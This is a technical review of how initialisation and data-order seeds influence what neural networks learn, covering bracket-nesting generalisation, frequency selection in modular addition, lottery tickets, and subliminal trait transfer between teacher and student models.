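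These 18 networks scored about 55 per cent because about 55 per cent of the OOD strings begin with a closing bracket. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent. The researchers identified the rule from the answers to individual strings, which formed a distinct cluster that overall accuracy could not have revealed.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* presents such clusters as evidence that networks either follow a rule or do not. It cites Qin and colleagues and the 2024 paper *Distributional scaling laws for emergent capabilities* by Zhao, Saphra and Kakade for the same view. Emergent capabilities are abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose the probability of learning a rule rises steadily from 10 per cent in small models to 90 per cent in large ones. A researcher who trains one model of each size would probably see accuracy jump from zero to 100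 per cent at some size, and different seeds could move the jump to another size. Training many seeds at each size would show the gradual change.

The bracket networks only partly fit this all-or-nothing view. Of the 270 networks, 66 scored exactly zero on the OOD test, 28 scored at least 90 per cent and 18 used the first bracket. The other 158 fell into none of these groups, although some scored close to zero. Only about half of the networks settled below 20 or above 80 per cent before the end of training. A complete description would therefore give the probability that a network settles on each rule and the probability that it settles on none.

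### Whether internal mechanisms predict the rule

Even when two networks behave identically on familiar inputs, their internal activity may show which rule each will apply to unfamiliar ones. The bracket study tested this by examining the networks' attention heads.

A string of brackets breaks the nesting rule at any position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. The researchers called an attention head hierarchical if its attention separated these positions from the others in at least 80 per cent of the relevant strings. They measured this only on familiar strings, then checked how each network classified unfamiliar ones.

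Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50 per cent on the OOD test, so having such a head was strong evidence that a network followed the nesting rule. Lacking one was weaker evidence against this, because only 68 per cent of the networks that scored above 50 per cent had one.

They also measured how well different predictors ranked networks not used to fit them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions from depth, width and weight decay alone scored 0.95, and predictions from the hierarchical heads scored 0.85. For networks with a combination of depth and weight decay absent from the fitting data, the scores fell to 0.54 and 0.73 respectively.

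To study the effect of seeds, the relevant comparison is between networks with identical settings. The researchers trained 79 networks on question formation, using the same design and training procedure and varying essentially only the seeds. The informative heads focused on the auxiliary of the main clause. They predicted the rule with a score of 0.76, so some of what the seeds had changed was visible in the networks' responses to familiar sentences. Because both initialisation and data order varied, the result cannot be attributed to either.

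A head can predict a rule without helping to carry it out. The researchers tested this by making heads attend equally to all the positions available to them. In the question networks, this changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the bracket networks, it lowered OOD accuracy when the network had heads that focused on the positions that broke the nesting rule, but raised it when the network had heads that focused on whichever positions matched the state of the string at its end.

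That second result applies when the researchers classified the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they used behaviour on familiar strings instead, disrupting attention tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. About a quarter of the heads that matched the final state on familiar strings focused on violations on unfamiliar ones.

Disrupting attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average. Attempts to trace a seed's effect through a circuit could therefore miss a component that looks unimportant on the training distribution but has a large influence outside it.

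The heads were also observed at the end of training, so they do not show what was present at the start. To connect them to the seeds, one could record which of the 270 published bracket networks have a hierarchical head and arrange the results by initialisation and data order. If the head appeared with the same initialisations whatever the data order, that would suggest the starting weights favour the mechanism as well as the rule it predicts.

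## A worked case: the frequencies a network learns for modular addition

Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers can list the features a network has learned. The network places numbers on circles, each circle has a frequency, and the set of frequencies differs from run to run. Evidence suggests that both initialisation and data order can influence the set. Frequencies that are stronger in the starting weights are more likely to survive training. LeDoux (2026, *The Order Is The Message*) made networks organise around a particular frequency just by sorting the training examples. No experiment on this task has crossed the two factors by training each of several initialisations with each of several data orders.

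### Adding by rotation

Addition modulo p works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers usually choose a prime number such as 113 for p and train a network to compute a + b modulo p for any two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1.

A network can place the number a on a circle at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p, by storing cos(ωa) and sin(ωa). The frequency k is the number of times the angle goes round the circle as a increases from 0 to p. Frequencies k and p − k give the same circle, so there are (p − 1)/2 different frequencies.

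Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network can do by multiplying the stored values:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa) cos(ωb) + cos(ωa) sin(ωb)

From these it calculates a score for every possible answer c:

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. Trained networks add up such scores over several key frequencies, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explain in *A Toy Model of Universality*.

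Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. With k = 1, each number is a seventh of a turn from the next, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. Together they make 411.4 degrees, or one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, which is the position of 1. This is correct, because 3 + 5 = 8, and 8 is 1 modulo 7. The scores for all seven answers are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
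| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answer, and with both frequencies this margin grows to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more when p is large. With p = 113, a single frequency gives a margin of only about 0.0015.

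In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this by removing all but a few circles from a trained network. The network could not do the task with one circle left, its loss was still high with two, and its loss was close to zero with three.

### Why many sets of frequencies tie

In the example with p = 7, frequencies 1 and 3 together would also give a margin of 1.60, as would 2 and 3, because the task has a symmetry. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero m keeps sums correct, since ma + mb = m(a + b). Frequency k on the new numbers is frequency km on the old ones, so this relabelling turns any solution into an equally good one that uses different frequencies.

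For p = 113, there are 56 frequencies and about 3.8 million possible sets of five. For each set, 55 others solve the task exactly as well.

The usual random starting weights don't favour any number over another either, so before training every frequency is equally likely to be learned. Something about the individual run must determine which ones the network learns, and it could be the starting weights, the data order or the choice of training pairs. The choice of pairs matters here because most experiments train on only some of the possible pairs and test on the others, and relabelling a random 30 per cent of the pairs gives a different 30 per cent. If one seed controls both the starting weights and this choice, a new seed changes two possible causes at once, even if the data order stays the same.

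### How the set varies between runs

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on modular addition and related tasks, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. All the networks used the same general algorithm, but which representations they learned (the counterparts of frequencies), and how many, varied with the seed. Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern weak universality.

Across 50 seeds on the task with five objects, most networks learned two representations, usually the same two, and one of the six candidates never appeared. The candidates differ in complexity, so some may be easier to learn whatever the seed. Modular addition is a cleaner test because its frequencies are exactly equal in complexity.

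Networks can also differ in how they add. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method described above the Clock and identifies a second, the Pizza, which uses the average of the two numbers' positions on the circle. When the numbers lie on opposite sides, their average is close to the centre, so the signal for that pair is weak at that frequency. Which method a network learned depended strongly on its width and attention strength, both design choices. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents the two methods as versions of a single, more general algorithm.

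Later studies also found that the frequencies vary. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes a transformer that learned only frequencies 1 and 12 in one run and others under other seeds. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the finding to modular multiplication, which networks can convert into addition with logarithms. About 80 per cent of seeds led to this solution, but the key frequencies varied. In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026), the researchers had to select the five strongest frequencies separately for each of six networks.

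None of these comparisons shows which source of randomness was responsible. Some experiments on this task use every training pair at every step, so they have no data order to vary. In these experiments, a new seed can change only the starting weights and the choice of training pairs.

### Competition in the starting weights

In a random embedding (the numbers a network stores for each input), all the frequencies have roughly similar strength. Ding and colleagues found that usually only three to five survived training, and asked whether the survivors had been stronger from the start.

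For each of ten random embeddings, they trained 50 networks that started with that embedding but differed in their other starting weights and their datasets, and counted how often each frequency survived. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. To test whether strength was a cause, they also altered the embedding directly. A frequency that they made much stronger than the rest survived almost every time, and one that they made much weaker rarely did.

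This is good evidence that the starting weights influence which frequencies survive, but they did not determine the outcome, since the surviving frequencies still varied between networks with the same embedding. When Ding and colleagues built embeddings with two strong frequencies and almost nothing at the others, training sometimes revived one of the near-absent frequencies. The correlation of 0.85 also describes averages over many runs, which are easier to predict than a single run.

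Their attempt to predict which individual frequencies would survive is harder to judge. A simple classifier using each frequency's strength and early rate of change was right 83.8 per cent of the time. But if p was 59, as in one of their other experiments, there were 29 frequencies. Predicting that none would survive would then be right 83 to 90 per cent of the time, unless the researchers balanced the numbers of surviving and non-surviving frequencies.

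He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derive the competition mathematically for a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron has one input weight θ[j] for every number j and one output weight ξ[j] for every answer j. Apart from a constant, each list of weights is a sum of waves:

θ[j] = Σ αₖ cos(2πkj/p + φₖ), ξ[j] = Σ βₖ cos(2πkj/p + ψₖ)

Here αₖ and βₖ are the sizes of the waves at frequency k, and φₖ and ψₖ are their phases, or how far they are shifted. In the simplified network, each neuron squares its input. This produces a wave in a + b with a phase of 2φₖ, and the output wave is most useful if it has the same phase. The misalignment is therefore Dₖ = 2φₖ − ψₖ. Early in training, the three quantities change as follows:

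dαₖ/dt ≈ 2p αₖ βₖ cos Dₖ

dβₖ/dt ≈ p αₖ² cos Dₖ

dDₖ/dt ≈ −p (4βₖ − αₖ²/βₖ) sin Dₖ

The competition then has four steps:

1. The weights start very small, so the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. At this stage the neurons barely affect one another, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron.
2. Each misalignment moves towards zero. A wave shrinks while its misalignment is more than 90 degrees and grows once it is less.
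3. Larger waves grow faster, because the growth rates depend on αₖ and βₖ themselves.
4. One frequency outgrows the others and dominates the neuron.

A small lead can be enough. Suppose the phases are aligned and αₖ is √2 times βₖ, a ratio that the equations preserve. They then reduce to dβₖ/dt = 2pβₖ², which has the solution

βₖ(t) = βₖ(0) / (1 − 2pβₖ(0)t)

If the wave at one frequency starts at size 1.0 and the wave at another starts at 0.9, the second has reached only 4.7 when the first reaches 10, and only 8.3 when the first reaches 100. The approximation fails once the weights are large, but by then the neuron has effectively settled on a frequency. For waves that start at the same size, He and colleagues prove that the one with the smallest misalignment dominates with high probability.

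The proof assumes that the network trains on every possible pair at every step. There is no data order and no choice of training pairs, so only the starting weights can break the tie between frequencies. The result shows that they are enough to break it, but not that they would still decide the outcome if data order also favoured a particular frequency.

The frequencies also compete within each neuron, not across the whole network. With p = 23 and 512 neurons, all 11 frequencies won in some neurons, with an average of about 47 neurons each. A new initialisation would change which neurons learned which frequency, but the network would still learn all 11.

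The starting weights can determine a network's set of frequencies only if some frequencies disappear from the whole network. Ding and colleagues found that fewer frequencies survived when the embedding was smaller. Weight decay also reduced the number of surviving frequencies. Without it, every frequency survived, but the network failed on pairs outside its training data.

### Orderings that choose the frequency

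LeDoux used a much larger prime, p = 9,973, and only 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs. Four small transformers started from the same weights and trained on the same pairs in batches of 256, for up to 5,000 passes. They differed only in the order in which they saw the pairs.

| Order | Repeated every pass? | Test accuracy | First dominant frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride: by the remainder of a divided by 99, then by a | Yes | 99.5% after 487 passes | 101 |
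| One random order | Yes | 99.5% after 659 passes | 2,205 |
| A new random order each pass | No | 0.30% after 5,000 passes | None |
| By the correct answer | Yes | 0.01%, equal to guessing | None |

With the stride order, frequency 101 was already the strongest in the embedding after three passes. Its multiples became prominent later, 202 at pass 21, 404 at pass 39 and 808 at pass 61.

The number 101 comes from the sorting rule. The first number in each pair, a, rises in steps of 99, and on the circle for frequency 101 a step of 99 covers

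101 × 99 / 9,973 = 1.0026 turns

so it ends almost where it began. There are about 30 training pairs for each value of a, so a batch contains only eight or nine values, all within about 8 degrees of one another on this circle. In general, the favoured frequency should be p divided by the stride, rounded to a whole number. LeDoux checked this in short runs with two other strides. A stride of 50 gave frequency 199 and a stride of 150 gave 66, both as predicted.

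LeDoux repeated the stride experiment with six seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the choice of training pairs. Frequency 101 came out strongest every time. One of the six networks stalled at 20 to 25 per cent accuracy, but it too had started with 101. With 4,986 possible frequencies, coincidence is not a realistic explanation. This order therefore had an effect that did not depend on the starting weights, at least for the six sets tested.

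The result for the random order that was repeated every pass is harder to interpret. LeDoux attributes frequency 2,205 to accidental patterns in that order. The network had the same starting weights as the one that settled on 101, so the weights alone did not determine the frequency. But those weights could still lead to 2,205 whenever the order has no stride that leads to another frequency. Runs with other seeds cannot separate these explanations, because each seed set both the starting weights and the random order. Training networks with different starting weights on the same random order would separate them.

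LeDoux explains the effect of order through the influence of each batch on the next. If the network trains on batch A and then on batch B, the gradient for B is approximately

∇L_B(θ) − η H_B ∇L_A(θ)

where η is the step size and H_B describes the curvature of the loss on B. The second term depends on which batch came first. When the order repeats, so does this influence, and its effects can accumulate in one direction.

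However, sorting the pairs also changes which pairs share a batch. A stride batch contains eight or nine values of a, whereas a shuffled batch contains about 250. The experiment cannot distinguish the effect of batch order from the effect of batch contents, and LeDoux treats the two as one factor. Shuffling the order of the stride batches while keeping each batch intact would separate them.

### What ordinary reshuffling would do

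Reshuffling the data before each pass should not favour any frequency in advance, because the relabelling argument applies to random orders as well as to random weights. A single shuffle may slightly favour some frequencies by chance, but the next will favour others. Over 500 passes, equal pushes in the same direction add up to 500 times the size of one push, while equal pushes in random directions typically add up to only about 22 times.

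LeDoux's measurements are consistent with this. In the reshuffled run, the order-dependent part of the gradient was about 2.8 times as large as the order-independent part, but its direction changed with every pass.

Data order could still affect which frequencies the network learns when several start with nearly equal strength. Small differences in strength grow quickly, so a slight change in the first few passes through the data might matter more than a larger one later. For instance, a shuffle that favoured frequency 7 would change the result only if the starting weights had already made 7 one of the stronger frequencies. In a crossed design, this would appear as an interaction between initialisation and data order rather than a main effect of data order.

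Order also mattered much less in an easier version of the task. With p = 97 and about a quarter of all pairs used for training, LeDoux's reshuffled networks took an average of 253 passes to learn it, compared with 230 for both repeated orders. With a tenth of the weight decay, the figures were 1,776 for reshuffling, 1,375 for the stride and 1,206 for the repeated random order. These comparisons cover only speed, so they do not show whether the repeated orders also determined which frequencies the networks learned.

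### The missing crossed experiment

LeDoux trained one initialisation with four data orders and six initialisations with one sorting rule, which covers one row and one column of a crossed design. The choice of training pairs changed along with the initialisation. Ding and colleagues kept only the embedding fixed and varied the other weights together with the dataset. Neither study's results are enough to estimate the interaction between initialisation and ordinary data order.

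A small experiment could separate the effects of the two seeds. Researchers could fix the training pairs for p = 113, combine ten initialisations with ten data-order seeds, and count how many key frequencies each pair of networks had in common. Two unrelated sets of five frequencies out of 56 share only 0.45 on average, so even a moderate effect would be easy to see. If networks with the same initialisation shared four or five frequencies despite different shuffles, the starting weights would largely determine which frequencies a network learns. If networks shared hardly any frequencies even when they had the same initialisation or the same data order, the set would depend on the combination of the two seeds or on noise. Rerunning some networks with both seeds unchanged would distinguish these two explanations.

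## Whether training selects features from the initial network

In networks that learn modular addition, frequencies that start out stronger are more likely to survive training. The hypothesis of selection from initial structure extends this to neural networks in general. The evidence supports a weak version of the hypothesis, in which the starting weights make some features more likely to be learned than others. It mostly counts against the strong version, in which networks with the same starting weights learn the same features regardless of data order.

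### The argument and its rivals

The argument runs as follows:

1. A randomly initialised network already contains candidate features, meaning units or subnetworks that respond weakly to some useful property of the input.
2. The candidates that start out strongest grow fastest and crowd out the rest.
3. Networks with the same initialisation therefore learn the same features, whatever the data order.
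4. Networks with different initialisations learn different features.

The conclusions in steps 3 and 4 need assumptions beyond the two premises. Step 3 assumes that data order never changes which candidate is ahead. Step 4 assumes that initialisations differ in their strongest candidates and that the data do not favour the same ones every time. Training could therefore strengthen candidates, as the premises describe, even if the initialisation does not determine which features appear.

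There are two main rival explanations. The first is that the data determine the features, because some features reduce the loss more than others and any large enough network learns those features. The second is that early training noise determines them, because small differences grow so quickly in the first part of training that every combination of initialisation and data order leads to a different result.

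The explanations predict different amounts of feature overlap between two networks:

| Explanation | Same initialisation and order | Same initialisation only | Same order only | Neither the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection from initial structure | High | High | Low | Low |
| Features determined by the data | High | High | High | High |
| Features settled by early training noise | High only if the arithmetic is identical too | Low | Low | Low |

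Each explanation could be correct for a different set of features. If the data determined the common features and the initialisation determined the rare ones, overlap would be fairly high in every column and a little higher in the first two.

### Candidates in an untrained network

There is good evidence that random networks contain useful structure. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) reviews work on "strong lottery tickets", which are subnetworks that perform well before their weights are trained. In one experiment, researchers started with a Wide ResNet-50, a large image classifier, with random weights and searched for connections to delete. The remaining connections kept their random values, and together they classified ImageNet photographs as well as a trained ResNet-34, which is a smaller network.

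Mathematicians have also proved that such subnetworks exist. For a target network of a common type, with width n and depth l, a random network about log(nl) times as wide and twice as deep contains a subnetwork that closely approximates the target.

However, finding the subnetwork is a form of learning. A network with N connections has 2ᴺ possible subnetworks, and the search uses training data to choose among them. The choice of connections can therefore hold much of the information that trained weights normally would.

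The proof also creates a problem for step 4 of the argument. If nearly every large random network contains an approximation of any smaller one, different initialisations contain much the same candidates. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting as a usable candidate for some feature. A layer of 500 units then has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one candidate, so the initialisation matters a great deal. With 5,000 units the chance is 99.3 per cent, so almost every initialisation contains one. As the number of candidates grows, their presence can therefore explain less of the difference between two networks.

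### Do the original weights matter?

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested whether the particular values of the starting weights help a network learn. Their procedure was:

1. Train a randomly initialised network.
2. Remove the weights that end up smallest.
3. Return the remaining weights to their initial values.
4. Train this smaller network on its own.

They usually repeated the cycle several times. If the small network matched the full one's accuracy without needing more training steps, they called it a winning ticket. As a control, they kept the same connections but redrew their starting weights at random.

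On handwritten digits, a ticket with 21 per cent of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38 per cent sooner than the full network. Compared with the same connections with redrawn weights, it reached that point 2.5 times as fast and was half a percentage point more accurate. Tickets remained at least as accurate as the full network until only about 3 per cent of the weights were left, whereas the redrawn versions were already less accurate than the full network at 21 per cent.

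Frankle and Carbin conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a subset of well-initialised weights, which is close to the selection hypothesis. They called this conjecture untested, and their experiment does not show whether it is true. They chose the ticket's connections after training, so the choice reflects the data and the data order as well as the starting weights. The result shows that the original values suit the connections that were kept, but not that those values determined which connections were kept.

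The advantage of the original weights also turned out to depend on the training settings. As *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* (2021) recounts, other researchers soon found that it disappeared with larger step sizes. Frankle and colleagues repeated the comparison on several image classifiers, with these accuracies:

| Network | Full network | Pruned, original weights | Pruned, redrawn weights |
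|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-20, step size 0.01 | 88.8% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-20, step size 0.1 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| VGG-16, step size 0.01 | 91.7% | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| VGG-16, step size 0.1 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

The pruned networks keep different shares of their weights, so results can be compared only within a row. Redrawing the weights lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by more than 4 points when training used small steps, but did not lower it with the larger steps that produce the better full network. This may be because small steps keep a network closer to its initial weights, giving those weights more influence.

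Frankle and colleagues could still find tickets in the larger networks if they reset the remaining weights to their values from shortly after training began. This worked only once the pruned network had become stable to changes in data order. According to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), researchers have used the same method to find tickets in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

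For these networks, the useful starting point is therefore the state after some early training, which favours the early-noise explanation. The random weights may still contain something useful that this way of pruning fails to isolate.

### Does the same initialisation give the same ticket?

Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, tested step 3 of the argument more directly. They trained and pruned a network five times from each of five sets of starting weights, letting the batches vary between runs, and compared the surviving connections. Two tickets that each keep t of a layer's N weights would share about t²/N weights by chance.

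In most layers, tickets from the same starting weights overlapped about as much as expected by chance. A few pairs overlapped more than twice as much, mainly in the first and last layers. A weight's rank among the initial values also poorly predicted its rank among the final ones. Results were similar for small convolutional networks and a ResNet-18.

When Grosse and Backes fixed some of the randomness in training, the overlap rose above chance, even between networks trained on different datasets. Shared starting weights may have contributed, but the training randomness that the runs now shared may have contributed too.

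These results count against the strong version of selection, although a ticket is a set of connections, and two networks could build the same features from different connections. Grosse and Backes compared the tickets' outputs to check whether the tickets were rearranged copies of one network. The outputs were never identical, and they differed more between tickets with the same starting weights than between tickets with different starting weights. But networks can share many features without producing identical outputs, so this check does not rule out substantial overlap in features.

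### How a trait passes between models

Experiments on subliminal learning offer another way to measure what two networks have in common. Researchers train a "teacher" language model to prefer an animal, for example dogs, and have it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those lists, which increases the student's preference for dogs. Cloud and colleagues (2026), who discovered the effect, found it when the teacher and student came from the same model but not when they had different initialisations.

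They also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student in broadly the same direction as the teacher's own change, or at worst in an unrelated direction. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises this theorem.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose both models start at θ₀, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For some input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights at θ₀. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction

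s = Jᵀ(JΔ)

The agreement between this step and the teacher's change is

s · Δ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The input can be anything, including random noise, but the derivation uses the same θ₀ and J for both models. If the models start with different weights, their outputs already differ before the teacher is trained, so the student's step also reflects that difference and may point in a different direction.

The theorem therefore gives a condition under which transfer should occur, but it does not show that transfer fails without that condition. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared initialisation is necessary, because two networks must start out very similar to end up with similar structures, unless training on similar data produces those structures anyway. This is essentially the selection argument, and it has the same gap, since networks that start out identical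 can still diverge.

The theorem also covers only one training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the effect through a full training run. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs, which were unrelated to digits, on images of random noise. It still classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

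In this small network, the student learned to recognise digits because its updates agreed weakly but persistently with the direction that would improve digit recognition. They agreed on 78 per cent of steps, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the agreeing part of each update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student copied the extra outputs just as well as before.

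### Transfer between Pythia models

Tang and colleagues tested whether language models need a shared initialisation for transfer, using Pythia models with 160 million weights, including the corrected weight-seed models. They measured transfer as the student's probability of naming the teacher's animal minus that of a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The medians below are in percentage points and cover only successful runs.

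| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median rise, four animals | Median rise, dog only |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are the same model | 97% | 35.3 | 49.0 |
| Initialisation only | 47% | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 5.6 |

A run counts as successful if its student gives the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of models. All four rows have far more successes than expected by chance, so transfer does not require a shared initialisation.

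The medians understate how much better transfer works between copies of the same model than between models that share a data order. The median of 35.3 covers almost every run between copies, while the median of 1.9 covers only the best sixth of runs between models that share a data order. A typical run between such models shows no clear transfer.

The difference between 1.9 and 0.8 is also not good evidence that sharing a data order helps. Preferences for dogs transfer more strongly than the others, and dogs account for 52 per cent of the successes in the "data order only" row but only 19 per cent in the "neither" row. For dogs alone, the median is higher for models that share neither seed. When Tang and colleagues compared all the runs, successful or not, the average rise did not differ significantly between the two groups.

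The advantage of a shared initialisation is more robust. Across all the dog runs, the average rise was about 7 points higher for models that shared only their initialisation than for models that shared neither seed. For copies of the same model, it was about 45 points higher.

A teacher and student from the same model begin with identical trained weights, which is much more than having the same seeds. Treating the same-model row as the case where both seeds match would put the interaction between the seeds at roughly 45 − 7 − 0 = 38 points, most of the total advantage. But in the rerun of Pythia-160M, matching both seeds gave only about as much transfer as sharing the initialisation alone. Most of the same-model advantage therefore seems to depend on details that matching both seeds did not reproduce, as the early-noise explanation would predict. The initialisation has a smaller effect of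 its own.

These comparisons use thousands of runs but very few pretrained models, and most runs differ only in the animal or the fine-tuning settings. All the pairs in the "initialisation only" row come from four models that share the starting weights of the original Pythia-160M. If those weights happened to be unusually good for transfer, the advantage would wrongly look general. The "data order only" row comes from three models. The significance tests move whole pairs of models between groups, which is better than treating every run as independent, but the pairs are not independent either, because each model appears in several of them.

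Results for OLMo models with a billion weights also differ from those for Pythia. These experiments varied the training corpus instead of the data order, and the animal was an elephant. Median rises among successful runs were 9.6 points for the same model, 2.1 for models that shared only their initialisation, 3.4 for models that shared only their corpus and 2.5 for models that shared neither. Across all runs, the last three groups did not differ significantly, so a shared initialisation had no detectable benefit. Changing the corpus alters training more than reshuffling the data does, which may have hidden any such benefit.

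The method of transfer also affects the result. In another set of Pythia experiments, students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its lists of numbers. Every student acquired the preference, and copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. If transfer measured only how many features two models share, the ranking should not change this much with the method.

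### Which features, or only where they are

Two networks that start from the same weights may share a common layout without having the same features. Zhang and Goldstein point out that models can also behave very similarly even if their weights have no common origin.

Brockers and colleagues investigated which parts of a shared initialisation matter for transfer. As in the experiment by Kitkana and Arora, the student learned to recognise digits by copying extra outputs on random noise. Before training the student, they redrew some of its starting weights:

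| Part of the student redrawn | Effect on digit recognition |
|---|---|
| One or both hidden layers | Weaker, but recovers with enough extra outputs |
| Layer that produces the extra outputs | Mostly disappears |
| Layer that produces the digit labels | Falls to guessing |

Transfer worked even when the student had a different architecture, as long as it shared the teacher's two output layers. The hidden layers, where one would expect to find the candidate features, did not need to match. Chauhan and Shah's *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* similarly describes the shared output weights as a common coordinate key.

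The output layers matter because they connect the extra outputs with the digit labels. A student that learns to produce the right extra outputs can classify digits only if its label layer maps the resulting activity to labels in the same way as the teacher's. The teacher and student therefore need the same relationship between extra outputs and digit labels, but their hidden units can be in different orders because of permutation symmetry.

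Something similar may occur in language models, where random starting weights could happen to link the word "dog" to certain numbers. Tang and colleagues found that much of the signal in Pythia lay in how often each number appeared. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained. If two models both represented dogs well but linked them to different numbers, little would transfer between them.

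The links also seem to develop during pretraining. In Pythia models, transfer through numbers was weak after 25,000 of the 143,000 training steps and rose sharply much later. The initialisation may influence which links form, but they are evidently not usable at the start of training.

### When neither seed is the cause

If a feature depends on a particular pairing of initialisation and data order, neither seed alone causes it. Such a feature does not support the strong version of selection, which requires an initialisation to favour the same features across many data orders.

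A milder form of selection is compatible with a strong interaction. The initial weights might limit which features a network can learn, while the data order determines which of those it does learn. In modular addition with p = 113, suppose each initialisation makes 10 of the 56 frequencies viable and the network learns 5 of them, depending on the data order. Two networks with the same initialisation but different data orders would then share 5 × 5/10 = 2.5 frequencies on average, compared with about 0.45 for unrelated networks and 5 if the initialisation fully determined the selection.

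Experiments on feature overlap should therefore report where a result falls between chance and the noise floor. An overlap of 2.5 would refute the claim that the starting weights determine the features, but it would also show that those weights rule out most of the alternatives.

### Features that every network learns

Some features, such as curve detectors in vision models, seem to appear whatever the seed. Because networks develop these features from different initialisations, the data or the shared architecture explains them better than the choice of initialisation does.

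Training might still build these features by strengthening structure already in the random weights. If every initialisation contains a suitable candidate, each network could learn the feature by selecting one, while the data determine whether the feature is learned at all. Evidence that training amplifies initial structure therefore does not by itself show that the initialisation affects the outcome. The wide modular-addition network of He and colleagues, which learned every frequency, is a clear example.

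This narrows the selection hypothesis to features that appear in only some networks. It also means that an average over all features can miss the effect. If 80 per cent of features appear in every network and the initialisation completely determines the other 20 per cent, networks with different initialisations will still share at least 80 per cent of their features.

### Changing part of the initial network

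Stronger evidence would come from changing only the supposed candidate in the initial network. Ding and colleagues did this for modular addition by strengthening or weakening single frequencies in the embedding. For other tasks, researchers would first have to find the candidate. They could train a network that learns a feature that varies between runs, such as an attention head that tracks whether brackets nest, and identify the weights responsible. They could then redraw only those weights in the initial network and train it again on many data orders.

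If the feature grew from a candidate in those weights, it should appear less often after researchers redraw them. The experiment needs a control in which they redraw the same number of weights elsewhere in the same layers, because changing even one weight can change the result of training. It also needs enough runs to estimate how often the feature appears. About 15 networks per group would usually be enough to detect a drop from 80 to 20 per cent, but detecting a drop from 60 to 40 per cent would take roughly 100 per group.

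The opposite test is transplanting, in which researchers would copy the candidate's starting weights into an initial network that rarely learns the feature and see whether it then learns the feature more often. This is difficult deep inside a network, because a unit's response depends on the layers before it and its effect depends on the layers after it. Exchanging whole blocks of layers would be easier. For example, two initial networks A and B give four combinations of early and late layers. Training each combination on the same set of data orders would show whether networks learn the feature more often with A's early layers, with A's late layers or only with both.

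Repeating the transplant with weights from a few hundred steps into training would help distinguish selection from the early-noise explanation. If weights from step 0 made the feature more common, the random network must have contained something that favoured it. If only the later weights had this effect, the first batches must have helped create the candidate.
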